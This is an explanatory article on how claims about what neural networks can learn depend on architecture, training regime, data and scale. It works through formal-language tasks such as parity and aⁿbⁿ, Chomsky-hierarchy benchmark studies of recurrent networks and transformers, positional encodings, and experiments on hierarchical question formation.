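# How claims about what neural networks can learn depend on training data, curriculum and scale

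## What is the difference between what a network could compute and what it learns to do?

An artificial neural network is a program that computes its output by passing numbers through many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Today's language models and image classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the factors by adjusting them until the outputs match a set of examples.

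The claim "neural networks can do X" can be read in two ways. It may mean that some setting of the weights would make a network do X, which a mathematician can sometimes prove without training anything. Or it may mean that networks do X after training, which someone has to test by training one. Whether a claim of the second kind holds depends on the training examples, their order, the size of the network and a number of choices that seem routine.

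### The vocabulary of training

The *architecture* of a network is how many units it has, how they connect and which function each one applies. A *recurrent network* reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. A *transformer*, the architecture behind most large language models, uses an operation called attention to compare all positions of the input with one another.

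A network's adjustable factors are called its *weights*. An architecture with one setting of its weights computes one function from inputs to outputs, and a different setting usually gives a different function. The *expressive capacity* of an architecture is the set of functions it can compute across all settings of its weights. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) similarly defines the expressiveness of transformers as a property independent of training.

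The *loss* is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. For yes-or-no tasks, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. *Gradient descent* trains the network by lowering the loss in small steps. At each step, the program works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, then moves all the weights slightly that way. It uses only the local slope of the loss and has no information about inputs missing from the training set.

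A network's starting weights are usually random. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different functions. The *training regime* is everything that determines a run's final weights: data, order, loss, optimizer (the exact rule for taking steps), starting weights, size and length of training. A network's *learned capacity* is what it demonstrably does, to a stated standard, after one particular run.

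### A scale for tasks

Comparing what a network could compute with what it learns to do requires tasks with an exact right answer at every input length, and formal language theory supplies them. A *language* is a set of strings over some alphabet. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) uses *recognizer* to mean any device that accepts or rejects a string. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted languages into four nested classes, now called the Chomsky hierarchy. Each class corresponds to a type of abstract machine, and the machines differ in their memory.

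| Level | Example language | Memory the recognizer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s | A fixed number of states, however long the string |
| Context-free | aⁿbⁿ: some number of a's, then equally many b's | States plus a stack, of which only the top item is accessible |
| Context-sensitive | aⁿbⁿcⁿ: equal runs of a's, b's and c's | States plus a tape whose length is proportional to the input |
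| Recursively enumerable | Descriptions of programs that eventually halt | States plus an unlimited tape |

The machine for the regular level is a *finite automaton*, whose next state depends only on its current state and the current symbol. It has no other memory, so it cannot recognize aⁿbⁿ. An automaton with ten states, for example, must land in the same state after two different numbers of a's, and from then on it cannot tell the two apart. Adding a stack solves this problem. Fitch and Friederici (2012), in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory*, compare it to a stack of cafeteria trays, where only the most recently added tray is within reach. The machine at the bottom of the table is the Turing machine, which can compute anything computable.

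Networks don't fit neatly into the Chomsky hierarchy. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that a finite automaton with a few counters, taking one step per symbol, recognizes aⁿbⁿ and even aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is context-sensitive, but fails on palindromes, which are only context-free. A device can therefore recognize a language on the third level without recognizing every language on the second, which complicates any experiment to place a trained network on the hierarchy.

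### Parity, by hand and by training

Parity is the question whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. Its finite automaton has two states and starts in Even.

| Current state | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Output in this state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 1 |

On the string 1011, the machine passes through the states Odd, Odd, Even and Odd. Its final output is 1, which is correct because the string has three 1s, an odd number. One bit of memory is enough for a string of any length.

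A recurrent network can carry that bit in its hidden state. The new bit has to be 1 when exactly one of the old bit and the incoming symbol is 1. If s is the sum of those two, one unit can output s and a second can output s − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The first unit minus twice the second equals the new bit, since it gives 0, 1 and 0 when s is 0, 1 and 2. The network's weights compute this combination at the next step. All the values stay whole numbers between 0 and 2, so rounding errors never build up and these two units compute parity at every length. More generally, *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) gives a recipe that turns any finite automaton into a simple recurrent network, with one hidden unit for each pairing of a state with a symbol (four, in the case of parity).

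The existence of these weights doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find them. The training set is finite, so a network that in effect stores every training string with its answer has the same zero loss as the two-state machine. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) describes a network that moved from the first solution to the second. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a recurrent network of 100 units on every string up to length ten and repeatedly extracted an automaton from it, counting two hidden states as one when they nearly coincided. The automaton first grew into a complete tree with a separate branch for every string, which is memorization. States began to merge at about the moment the training loss reached zero. Once enough of them had merged, the errors on longer strings disappeared at all lengths together, and in one test the network stayed correct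 on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. The final automaton had many more than two states, but the extra ones were duplicates, and a standard minimization algorithm reduced it to Even and Odd.

That was the good outcome, and it depended on the regime. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the scale of the starting weights, every run still fitted its training set. Accuracy on strings of length 100, though, jumped from chance to perfect once there was enough data and the starting weights were small enough. Their theory explains the jump. Two states can merge only if they require the same outputs on every continuation in the data, and only if

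C < N · G^(n − m).

Here N is the number of continuations in the training set, and G, below 1, is the scale of the starting weights. The shortest string leading to either state has length m, the shortest continuation has length n, and C is a constant that depends on the architecture. More data raises the right-hand side, and so do smaller starting weights if the strings leading to the states are longer than the shortest continuation. The paper acknowledges that the theory leaves out a good deal, including noise and any interaction among more than two states. The theory also covers only networks that fit the data, but on parity, gradient descent can stall before it fits anything. The order of the examples affects this problem.

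On the language aⁿbⁿ (n a's followed by n b's), training fell short of what the network could compute. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) set the weights of a small LSTM (a recurrent network with a protected memory cell) by hand to handle the language correctly for every n. They then trained the same architecture in 3,360 configurations, varying the size of the training set, the starting weights, the seed and the usual precautions against overfitting. The best network, chosen by its loss on held-out strings, had trained on values of n up to 21. It was correct up to n = 72 and failed at 73 because its internal count drifted.

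Lan and colleagues argue that an unlucky search does not explain this, and their results support them. The best network trained without early stopping or a penalty on the weights had a training loss of 0.357, against 0.358 for the hand-built one. The correct weights did not give the lowest training loss, so minimizing that loss would not lead gradient descent to them. The training strings were a random sample whose frequencies differed slightly from the true ones, and a network can lower its loss by fitting those differences.

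Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* by starting gradient descent at perfect weights. On aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and balanced brackets, training moved the networks away from those weights and made them worse on test strings, with or without the standard penalties on large weights.

Lan and colleagues' conclusion that such failures are inherent in the way people currently train networks is too strong as a general claim. Their networks had three hidden units and learned one language, and van Rossem and Saxe later trained networks to compute parity without error using plain gradient descent and no penalty. The results probably differ because the parity experiment included every short string with a definite answer, which left no sampling accidents to fit, and because parity requires tracking only a single bit,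 which does not drift the way a count does.

### Turing completeness and its price

The best-known result about what recurrent networks can compute is that they are *Turing complete*, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved this in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* for networks whose units pass on any number between 0 and 1 unchanged, and output 0 for anything lower and 1 for anything higher.

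The proof stores an unlimited memory in one number. A Turing machine's tape can be split at the reading head into two stacks, so it is enough to encode a stack. Siegelmann and Sontag write it as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is then 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To push a 0 onto a stack with value q, the network computes q/4 + 1/4; to push a 1, it computes q/4 + 3/4. To read the top symbol, it computes 4q − 2 and clips the result to between 0 and 1, which for 13/16 gives 1. To remove that 1, it computes 4q − 3, which leaves 1/4, the code for a lone 0. Codes with a 0 on top lie below 1/2 and codes with a 1 on top lie at 3/4 or above, and this gap ensures that clipping gives exactly 0 or 1. A network of 1,058 units can simulate a universal machine, taking about four steps for each of the machine's steps.

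The construction works only if the numbers have as many digits as the stack has symbols and the network can run for as long as the computation takes. Practical recurrent networks have fixed precision and take one step per symbol. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, places recurrent networks with hard-threshold units at the lowest level of the hierarchy under these practical conditions, and places recurrent networks at the highest level when both restrictions are removed.

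Weiss and colleagues asked what networks can still do under the practical conditions. The stack fails because, by their estimate, a 32-bit number is full after roughly 15 pushes, but some architectures can still count. An LSTM updates its memory cell by adding a new value to the old one, and two gates control how much of each goes in. With both gates fully open, and a new value of +1 for each a and −1 for each b, the cell holds the exact difference between the two counts. A recurrent network whose units output any positive sum unchanged (ReLU units) can also count, using one unit for increments and another for decrements. The older simple network with tanh units and the GRU, a popular relative of the LSTM, both squeeze their state into the range from −1 to 1. A growing count would need ever finer gradations within that range, so these two remain finite automata. The GRU therefore lacks the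 LSTM's ability to count, although practitioners had treated the two as near equivalents.

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) reaches a similar result by letting the weights grow so large that every tanh unit saturates, which leaves k units with at most 2ᵏ configurations. Summarizing the results in *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages*, Ackerman and Cybenko (2020) write that under these limits the GRU and the simple network accept exactly the regular languages, while the LSTM accepts the same languages as counting machines.

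*On the Computational Power of RNNs* proves that simple recurrent networks of finite precision recognize only regular languages, whatever activation function their units use. This seems to contradict Weiss and colleagues, who say that such networks can count without bound if they use ReLU units, but the two results define "finite precision" differently. Under the strict definition, a network's state has a fixed number of bits and therefore finitely many values, so every recurrent network is a finite automaton, including the LSTM. Weiss and colleagues instead let the counter grow. This is a mild idealization, because a 32-bit floating-point number can exactly represent every whole number up to about 16.7 million.

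None of these theorems involves training. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) calls it unlikely that gradient descent could easily learn constructions that exploit arbitrary precision, and Weiss and colleagues say much the same, but both are judgments rather than experimental findings. The LSTMs that Weiss and colleagues trained learned even the simpler counting solution only approximately. They counted in steps of unequal size, so errors accumulated on long strings.

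### Four claims behind one verb

"Can" may refer to any of four things.

- **What an architecture can express.** Some setting of the weights computes the function. A construction proves this, and only a proof can rule it out.
- **What a training regime can reach.** Runs under the regime end in the function at least some of the time. Because seeds vary, the natural answer is a frequency, such as three runs in five.
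- **What a given run learned.** This is one function, fixed by the final weights, including its outputs on inputs nobody has tried.
- **What a given test brings out.** This is a finite sample of that function's behaviour, scored in a particular way.

If a run learned parity, then its regime can reach parity and its architecture can express it. The reverse does not follow, because a regime may be unable to reach a function that the architecture can express, and a run may fail to learn a function that its regime can reach. But if no weights compute a function, no regime will find any that do, as long as the assumptions of the proof hold for the real machine. Butoi and colleagues observe that proofs of expressive capacity typically leave open whether training can reach the solution, and Abbasi and Hooshmand report the same gap in the literature on transformers.

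A test result is weak evidence of the function a network has learned. The test may miss something the network would do under other conditions. It may also overstate what the network has learned. For example, the best LSTM of Lan and colleagues would pass any test on strings of the language that stopped at n = 72. The result also depends on how the test is scored, since, as Abudy and colleagues note, a network can pick the right next symbol every time and still have the probabilities wrong.

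### The full form of a claim

A claim about what a network has learned to do has five parts: the architecture, the training regime, the task, the standard of success and the inputs. For example, the parity result is that a recurrent network, trained by gradient descent on enough short strings and starting from small enough weights, outputs the parity of each of 30 strings of length 100 without error.

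R is the slot that people most often leave out, and it contains the most details. A parity experiment in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) shows what these can include. The networks track five streams of −1s and 1s at once. The target for each stream is its running product, which is negative exactly when the number of −1s so far is odd. The training set has 10,000 sequences of length 20, with 2,000 more for validation and 2,000 for testing. Batches hold 128 sequences, the learning rate is 0.001 (0.0005 in a few runs), and training stops after 400 rounds without improvement on the validation set. The starting weights come from a uniform distribution whose range shrinks as the network widens, and each reported value is a mean over three to five seeds. A high score from this set-up is good evidence about sequences of length 20, but claims about length 200 would need another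 test.

Negative claims about learning have an even greater need to specify the architecture, training regime, success criterion and test inputs. The evidence for "Recurrent networks cannot learn this task" is usually that one architecture, trained under one regime with, say, five seeds, fell short of the criterion on those inputs, even though the claim is worded like a theorem. A different learning rate could overturn that finding, whereas a proof that no weights compute the task would hold under every training regime.

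## Can trained networks be placed on the Chomsky hierarchy?

In theory, recurrent networks fall at the bottom or the top of the Chomsky hierarchy, depending on the precision and running time assumed. Two teams have instead run large-scale experiments, training networks on tasks from every level and recording which levels each architecture reaches. Their results agree on parity and a few other tasks, but on a sorting task, one architecture came last in the first study and first in the second.

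### Turning strings into other strings

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used 15 tasks: four regular, four context-free and seven context-sensitive. All are transduction tasks, in which the network turns an input string into an output string. Reverse String, for example, turns abb into bba, while Parity Check outputs a single symbol. Delétang and colleagues avoided recognition tasks, in which the network decides whether a string belongs to a language, because these also require training strings from outside the language, and no general method produces a good enough finite set of such strings.

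Each training step used 128 fresh strings, all of the same random length between 1 and 40. After a million steps, a network had trained on 128 million strings. The test strings were 41 to 500 symbols long. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over all test lengths. The main results give the best score from ten seeds and three learning rates. A score of 90% or more counted as solving the task.

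The study compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a transformer and two recurrent networks with an external memory. The Stack-RNN can push a value onto a stack, pop one off or leave the stack alone. The Tape-RNN can write to a tape and move along it. Each blends its actions, such as 90% push and 10% nothing, so the memory's contents change smoothly with the weights and gradient descent can train the whole system. The main comparison of these five architectures accounts for 6,300 of the study's 20,910 runs, which also include many side experiments.

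| Task | Level | Simple recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity Check | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Even Pairs | Regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| Binary Multiplication | Context-sensitive | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
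| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Guessing scores 50% on these tasks, except on Bucket Sort, where it scores 20%. Delétang and colleagues placed the simple recurrent network at the regular level, the Stack-RNN at the context-free level and the Tape-RNN at the context-sensitive level. They placed the LSTM slightly above regular because it can count, and Bucket Sort, which sorts a string over five symbols, needs only five counters. The transformer did not fit the hierarchy well, since it failed three of the four regular tasks but solved Bucket Sort, which is context-sensitive.

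Both scores and internal behavior support the placement of the networks with external memory. Delétang and colleagues found that a Stack-RNN trained on Reverse String pushed every symbol until the input ended and then popped them all, which is the textbook algorithm. On parity, where a stack doesn't help, it never pushed anything. But each level had exceptions. The Stack-RNN scored 56.2% on a context-free equation-solving task, and the Tape-RNN failed three of the seven context-sensitive tasks. The Stack-RNN's success on Reverse String also depended on the length of the training strings. When none of them reached length 10, it memorized them and failed on longer ones.

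The transformer's results also depended on how it produced its output. In the main experiment, it gave all the output symbols at once. To confirm that this choice did not affect the placements, Delétang and colleagues ran a side experiment in which the networks produced the symbols one at a time and received each as input for the next. The recurrent networks' placements did not change, but the transformer gained one context-sensitive task and lost another. Its best score rose from 52.8% to 100% on Duplicate String and fell from 91.9% to 40.4% on Bucket Sort.

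Delétang and colleagues also suggested that the hierarchy might set a hard limit on what larger models and more data can achieve. In support, they trained transformers with 5 to 25 layers for up to ten million steps, and accuracy on parity never rose above 52%. Two features of the experiment weaken this evidence. All the extra data came from the same short lengths, and the larger networks did badly even on a task that the smaller ones had solved. On Even Pairs, which asks whether the first and last symbols match, the best score was 97.5% with five layers and 50.1% with twenty. Adding fifteen layers shouldn't make a network unable to express such a simple function, so the deep networks had probably failed to train. They acknowledge that a failure under their protocol does not rule out weights that would solve the task.

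### Accepting or rejecting strings

Butoi and colleagues objected that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies recognizers, so experiments on transduction provide evidence about a separate hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. They built FLaRe (Formal Language Recognition), a benchmark of 18 languages that includes counterparts of most of the earlier tasks. Binary addition, for instance, becomes the language of correct sums such as 110+01=10100, written with the lowest digit first.

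For each language, every network trained on the same 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, about half of which belonged to the language. Butoi and colleagues generated about half of the other strings at random and made the rest, which were much harder cases, by making a few random edits to strings from the language. They compared a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a transformer, each with five layers and about 64,000 weights, and tested them on strings of up to 500 symbols.

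Every experiment was run under two conditions, which differ in the *validation set*. The network never trains on the strings in this set, but its loss on them determines when to lower the learning rate, when to stop training and which snapshot of the network to keep.

- **"Inductive bias."** The validation strings have at most 40 symbols, like the training strings, so nothing in the run favours one way of extending the rule to longer strings over another. The score is the mean accuracy of ten runs, using whichever training objective gave the highest mean.
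- **"Expressivity."** The validation strings have up to 80 symbols, which favours snapshots that handle longer strings correctly. The score is the best of 40 runs, ten for each of four training objectives.

| Language | Transformer, bias | Simple recurrent, bias | LSTM, bias | Transformer, expr. | Simple recurrent, expr. | LSTM, expr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
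| Even Pairs | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Bucket Sort | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Every score under the second condition comes from a trained network, so the condition does not measure expressive capacity, despite its name. Butoi and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can recognize balanced brackets up to a fixed depth, yet their best transformer scored only 0.82 on such a language. The "expressivity" scores also aren't the best that training achieved in the study. On Bucket Sort, the best LSTM under this condition scored 0.83, but an LSTM that used the short validation strings reached 0.97, the study's highest score on that task.

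Scores a little above 0.9 also need careful interpretation. On Cycle Navigation, where a string lists moves around a five-position loop and then the final position, the best score of all three architectures was 0.93. All of them did poorly on strings that had the right format but the wrong final digit. The recurrent networks that scored 0.92 on Binary Addition made mistakes only on well-formed sums with a wrong answer. A network that checked the format and ignored the arithmetic would make exactly these mistakes. The 0.92 score is therefore compatible with Delétang and colleagues' finding that a simple recurrent network is no better than chance at producing the digits of a sum.

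Perfect or near-perfect scores are more informative. Counting only those scores, Butoi and colleagues found that all three architectures were limited to regular languages and Majority, which is context-free but can be recognized with only a counter.

### Rankings that changed between the studies

The simple recurrent network changed rank the most. On Bucket Sort, it had the lowest score of the five architectures in the first study, barely above chance, but the highest mean of the three in the second. On Even Pairs, both recurrent networks averaged 100% in the first study, against 67.7% for the transformer. In the second, the transformer led with a mean of 0.99, against 0.83 for the LSTM and 0.60 for the simple network. This reversal barely shows in the best scores, because every architecture had at least one good run in both studies.

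Butoi and colleagues list five more tasks on which the architectures ranked differently in the two studies: reversing a string, moving the odd-numbered symbols to the front, and binary addition, multiplication and square roots. These differences deserve less weight. In the first study, none of the three shared architectures learned any of these tasks, and their average scores on each task were within six points of one another, so their ranking could easily change by chance. In the second study, much of the difference on the arithmetic languages came from how well each architecture checked the format. The transformer, for instance, accepted some strings with extra plus or equals signs.

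Butoi and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the simple recurrent network did better: they used several layers, a different activation function (tanh) and dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the units at each training step. They also point out that recognition can add work. On Cycle Navigation, a recognizer has to check the string's format as well as find the final position, which may explain why their recurrent networks did not solve the task perfectly, although Delétang and colleagues' networks had.

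The studies also differed in other ways. Butoi and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 10,000 strings, while Delétang and colleagues used a stream of new ones. Delétang and colleagues gave their simple network and their LSTM the same number of units, which gives the LSTM about four times as many weights. Butoi and colleagues instead matched the number of weights. Their transformer could look only at earlier symbols, whereas the one in Delétang and colleagues' main experiment could look at the whole input. Because neither team changed these factors one at a time, nobody knows which changed the rankings.

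### Rankings that stayed the same

Butoi and colleagues also found that the order of the three architectures stayed the same between their two conditions on almost every language, a stability they call remarkable. The order changed slightly on two languages and more noticeably on Bucket Sort. The transformer had the lowest mean on 15 of the 18 languages under the first condition. Under the second, its best score was strictly the lowest on 12, and most of the remaining cases were ties or near-ties.

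For every run behind these rankings, Butoi and colleagues drew the learning rate and batch size at random, from ranges that spanned a factor of 100 and a factor of 32 respectively. Halving or doubling the number of weights rarely changed the best score by much. If the architecture contributed little and the rest of the training regime decided everything, the rankings should have been much less regular.

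The two studies also agree on some of the clearest cases. In both, the transformer failed on parity and on arithmetic modulo 5, while both kinds of recurrent network solved these tasks in at least some runs. None of the three architectures without external memory mastered reversing or copying in either study's main experiment.

A plausible explanation for the transformer's results is what Butoi and colleagues call *sensitivity*, meaning how readily the answer changes when one symbol does. Changing any symbol of a string flips its parity. The answer to Even Pairs depends only on the two end symbols, and one symbol can change the answer to Majority only when the counts are nearly equal. The transformer did badly on Parity and well on Even Pairs and Majority, which is consistent with earlier theoretical and experimental work on sensitivity. The Chomsky hierarchy gives the wrong order of difficulty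 here, since it puts Parity and Even Pairs on the same level and Majority above both.

The stable rankings across the two conditions are good evidence that architectures have different tendencies within this family of training regimes. They are much weaker evidence about other regimes, because the conditions share the training strings, the optimizer and the design of each network, and differ only in the validation strings and in the switch from a mean to a maximum. The longer validation strings did not reliably help. With one objective, the LSTM's mean accuracy on Parity was 0.90 with short validation strings and 0.75 with long ones. The reversals between the two studies are another reason for caution about generalizing to other regimes.

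### Changing the objective

Butoi and colleagues' full results include a cleaner comparison, because they trained the same networks on the same strings with four different objectives. The first used only the loss on the yes-or-no answer. The second added a language-modelling loss, for which the network predicts the next symbol of each string in the language. The third instead added a next-symbol loss, for which the network predicts the whole set of symbols that could legally come next. The fourth added both losses.

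On Parity, the next-symbol loss gives the network the parity of every prefix during training, because the end of the string counts as a possible next symbol and is legal exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd. The basic objective supplies only one bit for the whole string. With the basic objective alone, none of the 20 simple recurrent networks scored above 0.54, and the selected ones hadn't learned even their training strings. With the next-symbol loss added, some runs scored 1.00, so the architecture could already express the function, and the more informative target allowed gradient descent to find it.

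An objective that helps one architecture can hurt another. On Even Pairs, this reverses the order of the two recurrent networks:

| Objective on Even Pairs | Simple recurrent, best of 20 | LSTM, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answer only | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| With both additional losses | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Taken alone, the results in the first row suggest that the simple network cannot learn the language and the LSTM can, while those in the second row suggest the opposite. No objective was consistently best across the benchmark, although the basic one was best most often.

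Counting tasks show a different problem with the training objective, which is that the network that minimizes it may not be one that counts exactly. An LSTM can count exactly, but its mean accuracy was 0.95 on Majority and, in the first study, 79.4% on Bucket Sort, where its best run reached 99.3%. Lan and colleagues had found that their hand-built LSTM for aⁿbⁿ was not the minimum of the usual training loss. They got a different result with an objective called *minimum description length*, which adds the number of bits needed to write down the network to the number needed to encode the training strings using its predictions. A weight such as 0.9273 takes many more bits than a weight of exactly 1, so small adjustments that fit accidents of the training sample add more bits than they save.

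Under this objective, the correct network is an optimum. Abudy and colleagues likewise found that the objective favours exact solutions over approximations on several formal languages. A practical drawback is that the number of bits in a weight changes in jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

The transformer has its own difficulty with counting. Delétang and colleagues examined one that scored 61.9% on Cycle Navigation, where guessing would score 20%. Its first layer gave equal attention to all the relevant symbols. Because attention weights add up to one, this layer produces the proportion of each symbol, and later layers have to compute the count from that. One additional move changes a proportion by 0.05 in a string of 20 symbols, but by only 0.002 in a string of 500. As the strings grew, the internal values for the five possible answers moved closer together until the network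 could no longer separate them.

### Changing the position numbers

Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers usually receive a *positional encoding*, which gives each symbol's position. A network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols has never received position 41, which is a problem when it is tested on longer strings. Encodings based on the distance between two symbols have the same problem with distances longer than any in training. Delétang and colleagues suspected that this was why their transformers failed. They found that the activations in a transformer's first layer looked similar for strings of length 40 and 50, but completely different at length 150.

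Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, tested the idea on the same 15 tasks. For each batch, they picked random position numbers between 1 and 2,048 and sorted them. The symbols of a five-symbol string might have the positions 112, 407, 981, 1,350 and 1,902 instead of 1 to 5. These numbers give the symbols' order but no other information, and over many batches the network trains on the full range of positions it will need for long strings.

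The best scores with a distance-based encoding changed as follows:

| Task | Level | Ordinary positions | Randomized positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity Check | Regular | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Even Pairs | Regular | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Reverse String | Context-free | 58.3 | 95.1 |
| Missing Duplicate | Context-sensitive | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Duplicate String | Context-sensitive | 51.7 | 75.1 |
| Bucket Sort | Context-sensitive | 91.9 | 100.0 |

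In the Missing Duplicate task, the network must identify a hidden symbol in a string that consists of the same word twice. By the 90% standard, the transformer now solved one regular task, one context-free task and two context-sensitive ones, while its accuracy on parity remained at chance. The new results made the transformer even harder to place on the hierarchy.

Whether randomized positions change the architecture or the training regime is partly a matter of labelling, since the attention layers stay the same and only the numbers they receive differ. For Missing Duplicate, at least, the original failure clearly came from the training range, because a transformer with ordinary positions also passed 90% when Ruoss and colleagues trained it on strings of up to 500 symbols, though that took about 35 times as long. Their randomized-position method is also limited, because the experimenter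 must choose the maximum position in advance.

A later method removes this limit. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, draw positions from the continuous range between 0 and 1 during training, then space them evenly over the same range during testing, so the symbols in a longer string are closer together. On a copying task, their transformer with a sine-based encoding kept roughly 80% accuracy on inputs twice as long as any in training, although accuracy declined as inputs grew.

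In one check by Shimizu and colleagues, accuracy depended heavily on whether the test positions were distributed like the training positions, even though the architecture and task stayed the same. With another common encoding, the method averaged 83.7% on the longer copying inputs. Accuracy fell to zero when they drew the training positions from a bell curve but left the test positions evenly spaced. It returned to 81.9% when they spaced the test positions to match the bell curve.

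These methods have not solved parity. Ruoss and colleagues tried five randomized encodings, and the best scored 52.6%. However, Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024) prove in *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* that, for any fixed length, a transformer can reproduce the successive states of any finite automaton, including one that computes parity, to any desired precision. The number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the length, because each layer can merge the results for neighbouring stretches of the string. For parity, the first layer would combine pairs of symbols, the second groups of four and the third groups of eight. In their experiments on synthetic data, gradient descent found compact solutions of this kind.

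Butoi and colleagues' results on parity are consistent with this. The transformer they selected, trained with the next-symbol loss, classified 95% of new strings correctly when the strings had at most 40 symbols, but only 56% when the lengths ranged up to 500. It had learned a good approximation to parity over the lengths it trained on. The Chomsky hierarchy has no level for an approximation that holds only over some lengths, because its classes depend on what a machine does with strings of every length.

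## How do the training examples decide which rule a network learns?

If the training strings have at most 40 symbols, a network that computes parity only up to that length does as well on them as one that computes it at every length. This is an example of *underdetermination*. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many rules, so the examples alone don't determine which one a learner arrives at. That also depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at one rule rather than another when both fit the examples equally well.

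The rule a network learns depends on both its architecture and its training examples, so a failure on new inputs is hard to interpret. The architecture may be unable to learn the intended rule, or the examples may also fit another rule.

### Two rules for forming a question

English yes-or-no questions are the standard test case. A speaker turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "can", to the front. The *linear rule* moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it appears.

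| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The walrus does move | Does the walrus move? | Does the walrus move? |
| The walrus does like the newts that can sing | Does the walrus like the newts that can sing? | Does the walrus like the newts that can sing? |
| The walrus that can sing does move | Can the walrus that sing does move? | Does the walrus that can sing move? |

A learner could form English yes/no questions by moving the main auxiliary to the front (the hierarchical rule) or by moving the first auxiliary (the linear rule). Both rules produce the same question from a simple sentence, or from one with two auxiliaries if the main one comes first. They produce different questions when the subject contains an auxiliary, as in "the walrus that can sing". Chomsky argued that children hardly ever hear questions with subjects like this and still learn the hierarchical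 rule, so they must have an innate bias towards it. Other linguists dispute how rare these questions are.

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) tests the argument on recurrent networks. In half of the training examples, the network must turn a statement into a question, and all of these examples fit both rules. In the other half, it only has to copy a statement, and some of these statements are like the one about the singing walrus. In the test, the network must turn statements of that kind into questions. The score is the share of outputs that begin with the right auxiliary, so a network that follows the hierarchical rule gets 100% and one that follows the linear rule gets 0%.

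Most of the networks followed the linear rule. The median LSTM scored between 1% and 5%, depending on its type of attention, although a GRU with one type of attention reached 78%. McCoy and colleagues then tried a second task, changing past-tense sentences to the present tense, where the linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of its subject. Every network that read its input word by word followed the linear rule on this task. Only a network built around each sentence's correct parse tree favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks. The researchers concluded that human-like generalization may need syntactic structure in the architecture. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reached a similar conclusion about transformers and attributed their success on real language mainly to massive training sets.

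Later experiments contradicted the earlier conclusion about transformers without giving them syntax trees. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) showed that transformers can learn the hierarchical rule if training continues long after their scores on familiar sentence types have levelled off. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that the training objective mattered too. Its transformers averaged about 75% on the question test when trained with a full language-modelling loss, which covers every word of the example, including the input statement. Four other objectives did worse on this test, and only the full language-modelling loss gave high scores on all five tasks in the study. A GRU also learned the hierarchical rule with this loss, but not with a loss on the output alone.

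### Changing the sentences and keeping the network

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the architecture, the objective and the training questions fixed, and changed only the statements the model had to copy. They trained a six-layer transformer from scratch for 300,000 steps and repeated each experiment with the same 50 seeds. The questions never favoured either rule.

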